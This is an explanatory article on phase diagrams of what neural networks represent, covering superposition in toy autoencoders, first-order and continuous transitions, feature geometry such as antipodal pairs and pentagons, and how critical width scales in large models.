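# Phase diagrams of what neural networks represent, as data and training settings vary

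## What is a phase diagram of a network's representations?

A phase diagram of a neural network's representations is a map of what the network encodes internally under different training conditions. Its axes are quantities the experimenter sets, such as how rare a property is in the training data or how large the network is. Trained networks within one region of the map encode their inputs in the same general way, and the encoding changes abruptly at the border between regions. The idea comes from physics, where a phase diagram shows the temperatures and pressures at which water is ice, liquid or vapour. Researchers draw these maps because they want to predict when a network will learn a property of its data, and when it will infer a rule instead of memorising examples.

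### Networks and features

A neural network is a program that turns an input (a list of numbers) into an output by passing it through a series of layers. Bahri, Kadmon and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Mechanics of Deep Learning*, a review of what physics has contributed to the subject, write each layer in essentially this form:

x′ = φ(Wx + b)

Here x holds the activations of one layer and x′ those of the next. The function φ acts on each number separately. A common choice is the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The numbers in W and b are the network's weights, which stay the same for every input, while the activations change.

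Training searches for good weights, starting from random ones. The training program runs a batch of examples through the network and computes a loss, a single number that measures how far the outputs are from the right answers. It then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process thousands or millions of times. This procedure is called stochastic gradient descent (SGD), "stochastic" because each batch is drawn at random. A seed is the number that determines a run's random starting weights and the order of its data, so two runs with the same settings but different seeds can produce different networks. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during training.

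A representation is the pattern of internal activity by which a network encodes properties of its input, and a feature is one such property. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) start from the view that a feature usually corresponds to a direction among the activations. One of their examples is word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words inside a language model. Subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gives the list for "queen", so one direction encodes gender, whatever the person's rank. When several features are present at once, the activations are the sum of their directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. Elhage and colleagues treat this view as a well-supported hypothesis, and any diagram that identifies features with directions depends on it.

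Four quantities describe how hard it is to fit features into a network. The number of features is n, and the width m is the number of dimensions available to hold them. The sparsity S is the probability that a feature is absent from an input, so 1 − S is the probability that it is active. A feature for one particular famous person has a sparsity very close to 1, because hardly any text mentions that person. The importance I is the weight that the loss gives to errors on a feature. A network with more features than dimensions has to leave some out or let their directions overlap, which is called superposition. Overlap causes interference, meaning that one active feature causes an error in the reading of another. An experimenter can set all four quantities exactly in an artificial task, but can't set n, S or I for a language model that trains on web text, which is one reason why the cleanest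 diagrams come from toy networks.

### Control parameters, order parameters and two kinds of transition

When ice is warmed at ordinary pressure, its density barely changes until 0 °C, where it jumps as the ice melts. At 100 °C, the density falls more than a thousandfold as the water boils. Temperature and pressure are control parameters, the quantities an experimenter varies. Density is an order parameter, a measured quantity that shows which phase the water is in. The phase diagram has temperature on one axis, pressure on the other, and a line wherever the density jumps. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, point out that the density of water jumps even though the forces between its molecules are smooth. This is much of the appeal of comparing networks to water, since a network's weights also change only in small steps.

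In a network's phase diagram, sparsity, width or the amount of training data takes the place of temperature. A natural order parameter for a single feature is the length of its direction vector. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, this length is close to 1 when the network represents the feature and close to 0 when it does not. Elhage and colleagues also measure how much the feature's direction overlaps with those of all the other features.

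At a first-order transition, the best solution switches from one distinct solution to another. Suppose, as an invented example, that a network has no spare dimension, that ignoring an extra feature of importance I adds 0.2 × I to the loss, and that storing it adds a fixed 0.1 through interference. Ignoring the feature gives the lower loss until I reaches 0.5, after which storing it does. The lowest achievable loss therefore rises with I up to 0.5 and then stays flat, with a kink where the two loss lines cross. The order parameter, here the length of the feature's direction, jumps from 0 to 1 at the crossing, and no length in between is ever the best.

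At a continuous transition a single solution starts to slide. Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, give the textbook form, in which the effective loss depends on an order parameter q as

s(q) = (r/2)q² + (u/4)q⁴, with u > 0,

and the control parameter changes r. While r is positive, the lowest point is at q = 0. Once r is negative, it lies at q = ±√(−r/u), which starts from zero and grows. So q never jumps, but its curve against r has a kink at r = 0. The best loss is 0 on one side and −r²/4u on the other, and those two pieces join so gently that even the slope of the loss matches. Only its curvature breaks, hence the physicists' other name, second-order transition.

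Lavie and colleagues found both kinds in one task. They studied a single layer of attention, the mechanism a language model uses to draw on other tokens (words or pieces of words) in its input, and set it to copy the preceding token. With the standard form of attention, the best solution jumps to copying at about 300 training sequences, and the loss drops at the same point. With a simplified linear form, the layer first goes through a continuous transition, where it begins to average over all the tokens. It then moves towards copying through what physicists call a crossover, a change that may be quick but has no break. A crossover and a transition can look much the same on a graph with a dozen points.

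### How researchers draw the diagram

To make a phase diagram, an experimenter picks two control parameters and a grid of values, trains several networks with different seeds in each cell, measures one or more order parameters, assigns each cell to a phase, and draws boundaries between cells in different phases. For their smallest diagram, Elhage and colleagues used networks with two features and one dimension. They varied the second feature's importance from 0.1 to 10 on one axis and the sparsity of both features on the other. At each point they trained ten networks, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest. They then coloured the point by whether the second feature was not represented, shared the dimension with the first, or occupied it alone.

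*A Model Zoo on Phase Transitions in Neural Networks* (Schürholt, Meynent et al., 2025) covers a much larger scale, with about 2,500 networks of 11,000 to 900 million weights each and more than 60,000 checkpoints. In most of its collections, one axis is the width and the other is either the batch size or the learning rate (the size of each weight update), both of which affect how noisy training is. Each cell has three networks trained with different random seeds.

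Their measurements mostly describe the loss and say little about individual features. Besides the training loss itself, they measured its sharpness, meaning how strongly it curves upward around the final weights. Mode connectivity tells whether a path of low loss joins two separately trained networks; a negative value means that a barrier lies between them. The last measure is how similar the outputs of two such networks are. A scheme from earlier work then sorts every cell into one of five phases:

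| Phase in Schürholt and colleagues | Training loss | Sharpness | Mode connectivity | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I: underfitted and undersized | high | relatively large | negative | not used |
| II: underfitted | high | relatively large | positive | not used |
| III: undersized | small | relatively small | negative | not used |
| IV-A: generalising | small | relatively small | near zero | relatively large |
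| IV-B: overfitted | small | relatively small | near zero | relatively small |

### Cut-offs that create or hide a boundary

Most of the entries in that table are vague terms such as "relatively large", which someone has to turn into numerical thresholds before a computer can colour a cell. The choice of threshold hardly matters if the measured quantity jumps, because almost no cell has an intermediate value. But if the quantity rises gradually, different thresholds can put the border almost anywhere, and the map still looks as sharp as it would for a jump.

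The same goes for counting transitions over time. *Phase Transition Frequency as a Training Time Predictor of Test Accuracy* (2026) counts a transition whenever the separation between image classes inside the network changes by more than a threshold from one pass through the data to the next. On two standard image datasets, networks with more of these transitions ended with clearly lower test accuracy. But the count includes only changes large enough to pass the threshold, so lowering the threshold can never reduce it.

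Scoring rules can create jumps too. Suppose that a model's chance of getting each digit of a ten-digit answer right rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.99. If the digits are independent, its chance of getting the whole answer right is the tenth power of the single-digit chance. That is 0.001 when the single-digit chance is 0.5, 0.11 at 0.8, 0.35 at 0.9, and 0.90 at 0.99. Grading only whole answers will therefore make the ability seem to appear suddenly. Hong and Hong report that Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued this way against many of the sudden abilities reported in large language models. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) cites the dispute as a reason to insist on well-defined order parameters.

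Boundaries can also disappear from the diagram. Averaging over seeds can make an abrupt change look gradual. If half the seeds in a cell store a feature and half ignore it, the average length of its direction is 0.5, even though no single network has that value. Plotting the individual runs guards against this. A coarse grid can miss a narrow phase, and a poorly chosen order parameter may not show the change at all. Hong and Hong trained a small language model on Shakespeare and found an abrupt change in the words it produced that was not visible in the loss curve.

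### Three events with one name

Papers use "phase transition" for three different events, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others.

A phase diagram in the strict sense shows how the best solution changes as a setting, called the control parameter, varies. The researcher compares fully trained networks, or calculates the lowest possible loss, at many values of that parameter. In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) study the case where the control parameter is the number of training examples, and they note that it can also be a property of the data.

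A change during a single training run is different from crossing a phase boundary. The settings stay fixed, and the loss stays on a plateau and then drops as the weights rearrange. Chen and colleagues call this a dynamical transition and note that its formal status is still unclear, whereas a change in the preferred solution has an exact mathematical definition. Grokking, in which a network generalises long after it has fitted its training examples, is a well-known case. A sudden drop doesn't necessarily mean that a boundary is near, because the network may just have taken a long time to find a solution that was the best one all along.

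Jumps also appear across model sizes. Hong and Hong report that Wei and colleagues plotted the accuracy of several families of language models against size and saw steps in arithmetic, translation and reasoning where they might have expected smooth gains. Each point is a different network, often with more training data as well as more weights, so it is hard to say which quantity is the control parameter. Schürholt and colleagues consider it unsettled whether these steps are sharp transitions or products of the measurement.

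### Why a strict transition needs an infinite system

A strict physicist would object to much of this vocabulary, because in physics a phase transition is a mathematical break, and no finite system has one. Leo Kadanoff's *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories* (2009) and *Relating Theories via Renormalization* (2011) explain why. Physicists compute the bulk properties of a material from a sum with one exponential term for each arrangement of its parts. Every term is smooth, and a finite sum of smooth terms is smooth, so a break can appear only when the sum is infinite. A glass of water is finite too, but it has so many molecules that nobody could tell its very steep change from a jump.

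As a system grows, the changeover between two competing solutions gets closer to a sudden jump, because a given difference in effective loss has a larger effect on their probabilities. In the formula that Lavie and colleagues use, the ratio of the first solution's probability to the second's is exp(−Λ(s₁ − s₂)), where s₁ and s₂ are their effective losses and Λ grows with the size of the system. If the first solution's effective loss is lower by 0.01, it has about 52 per cent of the probability when Λ = 10 and over 99.99 per cent when Λ = 1,000.

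This suggests a test, which Zhao (2026) adopts in *From Approximation to Emergence*. The change in the order parameter should sharpen as width, data or compute increases; a steep curve alone is not enough. Few of the diagrams can meet that standard yet. *Phase diagram and eigenvalue dynamics of stochastic gradient descent* (2025) maps three phases against the noisiness of training and the spread of the initial weights, but it uses a small network and leaves the analysis of size to future work on wider ones. *Self-organized learning emerges from coherent coupling of critical neurons* (2025) reports a continuous transition in the links between neurons early in training, but the effect fades in larger models, which by Zhao's test counts against calling it a transition.

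The objection has less force against a calculated diagram of best solutions. The calculation takes the minimum loss rather than summing over arrangements, so there is a kink where two loss curves cross, whatever the network's size. Elhage and colleagues use "phase change" to mean any discontinuous change, not in the technical sense that requires infinite size. Noise and unlucky seeds do blur the measured diagram.

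A separate worry is that training may not reach equilibrium. Kadanoff's sums describe a system in which the probability of each arrangement depends only on its energy, however the system got there. SGD starts from one random point and runs for a limited time. Hong and Hong credit Bahri and colleagues with the caution that deep learning operates far from thermodynamic equilibrium, so "phase transition" is only a metaphor for a change of regime. But the review by Bahri and colleagues only raises the possibility that good generalisation is a "kinetic, nonequilibrium dynamical property of SGD", and calls the links between machine learning and nonequilibrium physics underexplored.

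Bahri and colleagues also describe a transition that needs no such caveat, in untrained networks with random weights in the limit of infinite width. The activations for two similar inputs grow more alike from layer to layer when the weights are small and less alike when the weights are large, with a definite boundary between the two regimes. For trained networks, an equilibrium calculation identifies the solution that should dominate at a given setting, but only experiments can show whether SGD reaches it.

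## When does a network give a feature its own direction, a shared one or none?

Elhage and colleagues built their toy network to study this choice directly. It compresses a list of n numbers into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then tries to reconstruct the list:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each number in x is one feature. The weights W form an m × n matrix, and column Wᵢ is the direction of feature i. To read a feature back, the network takes the dot product of its direction with h, adds a bias bᵢ and applies the ReLU. If only feature j is active, its reading before the bias and the ReLU is ‖Wⱼ‖²xⱼ, so the output is exactly right when Wⱼ has length 1 and the bias is zero. For any other feature i, the reading at that stage is (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)xⱼ. Feature i is inactive, so its output should be zero, and anything left after the ReLU is interference.

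In the training data each feature is independently zero with probability S, and otherwise takes a random value spread evenly between 0 and 1. The loss is the average squared error, weighted by importance:

L = average of Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

An early experiment in "Toy Models of Superposition" trained a network to represent five features of differing importance in two dimensions. When the features were dense, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and did not represent the other three. At 80 per cent sparsity, it represented four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

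### Why a linear network never shares

Without the ReLU, none of this happens. A linear network stores the m most important features and drops the rest, however sparse they are. Elhage and colleagues explain why with a formula adapted from earlier work by Saxe and colleagues on linear networks. Up to a constant factor, the loss is

L ~ Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

The first sum falls as the network stores more features, an effect called feature benefit. The second sum measures interference. Take two features of importance 1 in a single dimension. Storing only one adds 1 to the first sum and nothing to the second. Storing both, with weights 1 and −1, adds nothing to the first sum and 2 to the second. Shortening both weights to 1/√2 lowers the total to 1, the same as storing only one feature. Making the features rarer doesn't favor storing both either, because interference occurs in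 a linear network even when only one feature is active, so the benefit and the interference shrink together.

The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general bound. If the n features are uncorrelated, with zero mean and equal variance σ², any linear reconstruction from m dimensions has a total squared error of at least σ²(n − m). Storing m features perfectly and dropping the others gives exactly this error, so overlapping directions can't do better, even if the network learns separate weights for reading the features out.

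The ReLU changes this because it deletes negative readings. For inputs with a single active feature of value 1, the loss becomes

L₁ = Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖² + bᵢ))² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ ReLU(Wᵢ·Wⱼ + bⱼ)²

and with zero bias a negative dot product now costs nothing. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, use three colours in a plane as an illustration. Red, green and blue point 120 degrees apart, so the dot product of any two is −1/2. Pure red gives readings of 1, −1/2 and −1/2, which the ReLU turns into 1, 0 and 0. White is a different matter: the three directions cancel, and the network can't tell white from black. Small positive dot products are manageable too. A slightly negative bias pushes the unwanted readings below zero, and longer direction vectors make up for what the bias takes off the wanted one.

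For two features with opposite directions, sharing causes an error only when both are active. Each feature is active with probability p = 1 − S, so both are active with probability p². Dropping a feature causes an error whenever it is active, which happens with probability p. As p falls, p² shrinks relative to p, which is why superposition appears when features are sparse.

### The diagram for two features in one dimension

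With one dimension, each feature's direction is a single number. Elhage and colleagues compare three choices of weights, which drop the extra feature, drop the first one, or store both in opposite directions (an antipodal pair). Let the first feature have importance 1, the extra one have importance I, and the biases be zero.

The square of a value spread evenly between 0 and 1 averages 1/3, so dropping the extra feature gives a loss of Ip/3 and dropping the first gives a loss of p/3. For the antipodal pair, the readings are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁), which are exact when at most one feature is active. If both are active with values 0.9 and 0.4, the readings are 0.5 and 0, each too low by 0.4, the smaller of the two values. The square of the smaller of two such random values averages 1/6, which gives a loss of (1 + I)p²/6. The last two columns show the results for I = 0.5.

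| Weights | Outcome | Loss | At p = 0.8 | At p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 0] | extra feature dropped | Ip/3 | 0.133 | 0.083 |
| [0, 1] | first feature dropped | p/3 | 0.267 | 0.167 |
| [1, −1] | both features share | (1 + I)p²/6 | 0.160 | 0.063 |

Dropping the extra feature is best at p = 0.8 and sharing is best at p = 0.5. Setting the losses equal gives the boundaries of the whole diagram:

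p = 2I/(1 + I) for I below 1 (extra feature dropped above the line, shared below it)

p = 2/(1 + I) for I above 1 (extra feature alone above the line, shared below it)

For I = 0.5, the border is at p = 2/3, where both losses equal 0.111. At that point, the loss from dropping grows with p at a rate of 1/6 and the loss from sharing at a rate of 1/3. The loss from sharing grows twice as fast everywhere on the border because it is proportional to p², while the loss from dropping is proportional to p. The lowest achievable loss therefore has a kink at the border, and the length of the extra feature's direction jumps between 0 and 1, so the transition is first-order.

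On the diagram, the region where features share a direction is a wedge. It spans values of importance I from about 0.05 to 19 at p = 0.1 but only 0.67 to 1.5 at p = 0.8, and it narrows to a point at p = 1 and I = 1, where all three regions meet.

### What the three choices leave out

A trained network can set the bias for a dropped feature to the feature's average value, p/2, instead of outputting zero. Shi and colleagues make the same point about a similar example with on/off features. In the two-feature network, the loss from dropping the extra feature then falls from Ip/3 to I(p/3 − p²/4). If the antipodal pair still has no bias, the border for I up to 1 moves to p = 4I/(2 + 5I). With I = 0.5, the border is at p = 0.44 instead of 0.67, so at p = 0.5 dropping the feature now gives a lower loss than the antipodal pair (0.052 versus 0.063).

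The restriction to three sets of weights also affects the result. In the conference talk *Exact Phase Transitions in TMS*, Gerraty (2023) derived the exact loss for two equally important features with any pair of weights and no bias. The three-choice calculation makes sharing the best option at every sparsity above zero, but in the exact solution the antipodal pair is best only above S ≈ 0.418. Below that, the best weights are both 1/√2, so both readings are the average of x₁ and x₂, which preserves their total but not their individual values. This transition is also first-order, but the length of a feature's direction would be a poor order parameter for it, because the length changes only from 0.71 to 1.06 at the transition, while the dot product of the two directions changes from 0.5 to −1.13.

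Tom McGrath of DeepMind had already found this "confused feature" phase, in a comment that Elhage and colleagues published alongside their paper. It occurs when sparsity is low and both features are important. McGrath's solution also includes a transition where the best weights change smoothly with sparsity instead of jumping. So the first-order result is exact for the three-choice calculation, but it does not hold for every border when the weights can vary freely.

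The measured diagram, in which p runs from 1 down to 0.01, has the same general shape as the one from the simple calculation. Trained networks fall into the same three regions, and the change between regions looks abrupt over most of the diagram but blurred near the point where all three meet. Averaging over seeds could cause some of that blur, but McGrath's calculation, which has no noise, also predicts a gradual change there.

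### A third feature and a second dimension

Elhage and colleagues then asked what happens when an extra feature competes with two others, each of importance 1, for two dimensions. They compared four arrangements, in which the network drops the extra feature, drops one of the others, pairs the extra feature with one of the others, or pairs the other two and gives the extra feature its own dimension.

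With zero biases, the losses follow from the two-feature case. Pairing the extra feature with another gives a loss of (1 + I)p²/6, and pairing the other two gives p²/3. When I is above 1, the second loss is smaller at any sparsity, and it is also smaller than the loss from dropping one of the others, p/3. An extra feature that is even slightly more important than the others therefore gets its own dimension, and they share the remaining one. When I is below 1, the extra feature is either dropped or paired, and the border is again p = 2I/(1 + I).

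The extra feature can cross the line at I = 1 just because the other two become less important, even if its own data stays the same. Trained networks again showed abrupt changes between arrangements. The calculation leaves out one natural candidate, the triangle in which all three features share the plane.

### Fractions of a dimension

With more features, there are many different ways to share directions. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 equally important features and m = 30 dimensions, and varied the sparsity. The sum of the features' squared lengths, ‖W‖², is roughly the number of stored features, since each stored feature has a length of about 1. The ratio m/‖W‖² is therefore roughly the number of dimensions per stored feature. As the features get sparser, this ratio falls, with plateaus at 1 and at 1/2. The plateau at 1/2 extends over a wide range of sparsity, and there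 the features form antipodal pairs, two to a dimension.

An average can hide a mixture, so they also defined a dimensionality for each feature separately:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ(Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²

Here Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to length 1, and the sum includes the feature itself. A feature of length 1 that is perpendicular to all the others has D = 1. In an antipodal pair, D = 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. In a triangle the other two directions each add (−1/2)² to the denominator, so D = 1/1.5 = 2/3. Plotted this way, the features in the trained networks gathered at a handful of fractions, each of which belongs to a particular shape:

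| Shape | Features | Dimensions they occupy | Dimensionality of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Antipodal pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism (a cube with one face twisted) | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

Several of these shapes also solve the Thomson problem of how electrons spread out on a sphere when they repel one another. This is because, when the stored features all have length 1, equal importance and no bias, interference is the only part of L₁ that depends on their arrangement, and it acts like a repulsion between points on a sphere.

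One exception is the triangular bipyramid, the shape that five electrons form on an ordinary sphere, with three around the equator and one at each pole. Five features in three dimensions would average 3/5 of a dimension each, but no cluster appeared at 3/5. The shape consists of a triangle and an antipodal pair in perpendicular subspaces, which don't interfere with each other, so the triangle's features sat at 2/3 and the pair's at 1/2.

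In *Spectral Superposition*, Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) tested how general this is in 3,200 training runs of the same model, with 1,024 features, widths from 16 to 512 and sparsities from 0 to 0.99. In nearly all the runs the dimensionalities added up to about m, so the networks were using almost all their available dimensions. The fit was slightly looser at high sparsity. They also proved that if the total is exactly m, the features must split into groups that occupy mutually perpendicular subspaces, and the directions within each group must be spread evenly, so that no direction in the subspace is favoured. All the shapes in the table meet this condition.

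The theorem does not explain the simple fractions, though, because a group can be any size, and a large group can divide its dimensions in any proportion.

### Why a feature gets all, half or something in between

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, treat dimensions as a limited resource to be divided among features. They call each feature's share its "capacity", which is the same quantity as Elhage and colleagues' dimensionality. Loss is lowest when each extra amount of capacity goes to the feature for which it reduces the loss most. If returns diminish, so that the first tenth of a dimension helps a feature more than the last tenth, the best allocation spreads capacity until a little more would reduce the loss equally for every feature that shares. If returns grow, so that the last tenth helps more than the first, every feature gets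 either a whole dimension or nothing.

They solved this exactly for a different task, in which the network has to output a weighted sum of the squares of the features rather than reconstruct them. The control parameter is the kurtosis k, the average fourth power of a feature once its mean is 0 and its variance 1. Sparser features have a higher kurtosis. Suppose that one feature has importance V and the rest have importance 1. For k above 3, the network ignores that feature when

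V ≤ 2(n − 1) / [(k − 3)m + 2(n − 1)]

and gives it a full dimension when

V ≥ (k − 1)(n − 1) / [(k − 3)(m − 1) + 2(n − 1)]

Both limits equal 1 at k = 3. For features that are uniform around zero when active, k = 1.8/p, so this happens at p = 0.6. If features are denser than that, the capacity jumps from 0 to 1 as V passes 1, which is a first-order transition. Sparser features share directions over a range of V, with a continuous transition at each end. For six features in three dimensions at p = 0.1, the range runs from V = 0.18 to V = 2.1. The capacity rises steadily across it, passing 1/2 at V = 1, and has a kink at each end.

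The kind of transition therefore depends on the task as well as the data. Scherlis and colleagues also trained the reconstruction network of Elhage and colleagues with six features, and found a large region where the capacity stayed close to 1/2, as it would for antipodal pairs. The features that share dimensions form one big group in their own model, so capacity can change gradually, but they form many small groups in the reconstruction network, where the capacity of a pair that fills one dimension can't easily shrink by a twentieth.

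Their diagrams also show that a very important feature can still share a direction, although the two-feature map might suggest otherwise. With six features in three dimensions, the reconstruction network kept a feature in superposition even when it was orders of magnitude more important than any other, but with five dimensions it did not. Replacing the ReLU with a squaring function or with GeLU, a smoothed relative of the ReLU, also changed the maps. The formula p = 2I/(1 + I) therefore describes one small network with one activation function.

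### Unequal and related features

The regular shapes come from features that are all alike and independent of one another. Elhage and colleagues varied how common one of five features was in a two-dimensional network with p = 0.05. When all five were equally common, they formed a regular pentagon. Making one feature more common gradually pushed its neighbours away, and making it rarer let them move closer. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best solution switched to two antipodal pairs, with the rare feature dropped. The other four features went from 2/5 of a dimension each to 1/2, and the rare one went to 0, so the total stayed at 2. The switch is first-order because the loss curves of the two shapes cross there. To see it, they had to train each network several times and keep the best run, since training often stopped at the worse of the two shapes.

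A feature can disappear from a network's representation when it becomes only moderately rarer, even if its importance and the network's size stay the same. Sparsity favours superposition when it applies to all the features at once, but a feature that is rarer than its competitors affects the loss less and is dropped first.

The lowest-loss solutions put features that tend to occur together in perpendicular directions if there is room, because they would otherwise interfere often. If there isn't room, the features end up side by side, and if space is tighter still, they merge into a single direction that represents their sum. Features that never occur together end up in opposite directions. Elhage and colleagues trained networks on three pairs of features in two dimensions, where the members of a pair were always active together. Up to about p = 0.05, the six directions formed a hexagon, with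 partners next to each other. One pair was merged when p was between roughly 0.05 and 0.15, two between 0.15 and 0.2, and all three between 0.25 and 0.5. Above 0.5, the networks found the same solution a linear network would.

### Doubts about the geometry in real networks

Elhage and colleagues say the geometry seems "too elegant to be true" and think there is a good chance it is at least partly a quirk of the toy model. They expect superposition itself to carry over to real networks but are much less certain that the geometry will.

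Later evidence supports their caution. Ivanov and colleagues confirmed that the dimensionalities add up to the width, but only in toy models. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026), a study of correlated features, notes that the polytopes other researchers have reported for categories in language models differ from the regular ones in the toy networks. Shi and colleagues describe the study's models as forming clusters and rings when the features are correlated, much like some structures in language models. They also cite language-model representations that don't fit the idea of one direction per feature, including quantities that lie along a curve and concepts that take up several dimensions.

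The exact fractions depend on equal, independent features and on this particular loss, and the features of real text are neither equal nor independent. The comparison between p and p² requires only a nonlinearity that can remove interference and features that rarely occur together, so it is more likely than the exact fractions to hold in a language model.

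## What happens to these boundaries in large models?

In the two-feature diagram, the length of a feature's direction jumps from 0 to 1 at the border. A network with thousands of features may still store or drop each one outright, but the share it stores can rise gradually. In *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained the autoencoder of Elhage and colleagues on n = 10,000 independent and equally important features. They varied the width m and the mean number of features active in an input, Ē, which equals np when every feature is active with probability p. Active features took values spread evenly between 0 and 2.

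### Partial and full representation

In narrow networks the features split into two groups, even though nothing in the data distinguishes them. The feature directions have lengths of around 1 in one group and almost 0 in the other, and the biases split in the same way. As the network gets wider, more features join the first group, and above a critical width m* all of them belong to it.

To count the stored features, Guo and colleagues use a quantity called the participation ratio:

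r = (Σᵢ‖Wᵢ‖²)² / Σᵢ‖Wᵢ‖⁴

If k directions have the same length and the rest have length zero, r is exactly k. A direction of length 0.1 adds little to r when the others have length 1. The order parameter is r/n, the share of features stored. The transition is continuous because r/n rises with the width without jumping, reaches 1 at m* and stays there.

Superposition occurs on both sides of m*. Even the narrow networks stored more features than they had dimensions. "Partial" means only that some features are not stored. The number of features stored per dimension peaked near the transition.

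When Guo and colleagues repeated several settings with ten seeds, the results barely differed. This suggests that the measurements are reliable, but it is slightly at odds with a continuous transition, near which fluctuations should grow. The spread in r/n grew only mildly, and the spread in the loss had no peak. Guo and colleagues used their diagrams to find how m* varies and did not try to locate it precisely, so their results don't show whether the kink sharpens with size, as Zhao's test requires.

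### How the calculation finds the critical width

Guo and colleagues explain the transition with what they call the partial random projection approximation. It replaces the trained network with a simpler one, in which r features have directions of equal length and the same bias, while the other n − r have no direction at all. The average loss per feature is then

L = (r/n)L_rep + (1 − r/n)L_unrep

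When a model drops a feature and outputs the feature's average value instead, the error equals the feature's variance, (4/3)p − p², or about (4/3)p if the feature is rare. Making the model wider doesn't change this error.

A stored feature suffers from crosstalk, the summed interference from all the other active features. With many small contributions, the sum is roughly Gaussian noise. Its variance is the product of three factors: the number of active stored features (about pr), the mean square of an active value (4/3), and the mean squared overlap between two directions. The Welch bound, a result from signal processing, limits how small the last factor can be. For r directions of length 1 in m dimensions, it is at least

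(r − m) / (m(r − 1))

For three directions in a plane, the bound is 1/4, the square of the −1/2 overlap in the triangle from the previous section. When r is much larger than m, the bound is close to 1/m. Randomly chosen directions also have a mean squared overlap of about 1/m, which is how the approximation got its name.

A negative bias and the ReLU together remove most of the noise from inactive features. The rarer the features are, the more inactive ones there are for each active one, so the bias has to cut further into the tail of the noise, and this distorts the active features more. After choosing the best length and bias, Guo and colleagues get, for rare features and a wide enough network,

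L_rep ≈ (2/3)p²(r/m) ln(1/p)

The last step is to choose the r that minimises L. Each of the r stored features receives noise from all the others, so their total loss grows as r², while the saving from not dropping them grows only as r. The best r therefore usually lies somewhere in between, and it moves up smoothly as m increases:

r/n = m/m* below m*, and r/n = 1 above it, where m* = Ē ln(n/Ē)

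For Ē = 50 and n = 10,000, the critical width is about 265. Substituting the best r back into the loss gives the following values.

| Width | Share of features stored | Loss, relative to dropping every feature |
|---|---|---|
| 66 | 25% | 0.875 |
| 132 | 50% | 0.75 |
| 265 | 100% | 0.5 |
| 530 | 100% | 0.25 |
| 1,060 | 100% | 0.125 |

Below m*, the loss falls linearly with m, and above it the loss is proportional to 1/m. Only the curvature jumps where the two pieces meet, as in a textbook continuous phase transition. Far below m*, where most of the loss comes from dropped features, the loss is proportional to Ē. Far above m*, it grows roughly as Ē², because more active features mean more readings to get right and more noise in each.

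The optimal boundary is at a width of about 264. A cruder argument would put it where a stored feature adds as much to the loss as a dropped one, at about half that width (132), but this ignores the noise that storing one more feature adds to all the features already stored.

The figure of 265 is less certain than the formula's general form. For Ē = 50, Guo and colleagues treat trained networks as fully represented at widths of 350 and above. The simplified formula also predicts that m* rises when active values are more spread out, but in the trained networks it fell. A numerical version of the approximation, without the last simplifications, correctly predicts the fall. When Guo and colleagues varied Ē, the measured critical widths did follow Ē ln(n/Ē) up to a constant factor.

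The same expression appears in compressed sensing, the study of how to recover a long list of mostly zeros from a few measurements. About k ln(n/k) random measurements, up to a constant factor, are enough to recover a list of n numbers with k nonzero entries. By contrast, Shi and colleagues note that a purely linear readout needs a width nearly quadratic in k if it has to work for every combination of active features. The agreement with compressed sensing is a little surprising, because compressed sensing methods search for the sparsest list that fits the measurements and can recover it exactly, while the autoencoder has a single ReLU step and always leaves some error.

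### The regular shapes give way to statistics

This calculation leaves out the pentagons and antipodal pairs of the small networks. Cowsik, Dolev and Infanger (2024) had already shown why this is possible in *The Persian Rug*. They trained a similar autoencoder, with separate weights for storing and reading, on up to 8,192 interchangeable features. The features became more alike as the network grew. In a network with 512 features and p = 0.045, each feature's own reading was multiplied by 1.29 and each bias was about −0.18, both with a spread of only 0.01, and the overlaps between features looked like noise.

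In that situation the loss depends on only three numbers: how strongly a feature's output responds to that feature, the bias, and the variance of the noise. Cowsik and colleagues tested this by building a set of weights by hand from a regular pattern of +1s and −1s. After they tuned the strength and the bias, the loss matched that of the trained networks, even though the hand-built weights looked like a woven carpet and the trained weights did not. When all n features are stored equally, each gets m/n of a dimension, which can be any fraction.

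The loss laws of Cowsik and colleagues agree with those of Guo and colleagues, apart from logarithmic factors. The loss is proportional to p when m/n is far below p, and to p²n/m when m/n is far above p. But Cowsik and colleagues describe networks that store every feature, with no partial phase. One possible reason is that their grid of m/n values skipped the partial phase, which takes up less than 3 per cent of the possible widths when Ē = 50 and n = 10,000.

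### Unequal and correlated features

Real features differ in how often they occur. Guo and colleagues made the probability of the i-th most common feature proportional to i^(−ε), so a larger ε makes the distribution more uneven. Greater unevenness raised the critical width, because the rarest features are the last ones worth storing. It also lowered the loss, because the common features took a larger share of the dimensions and received less noise.

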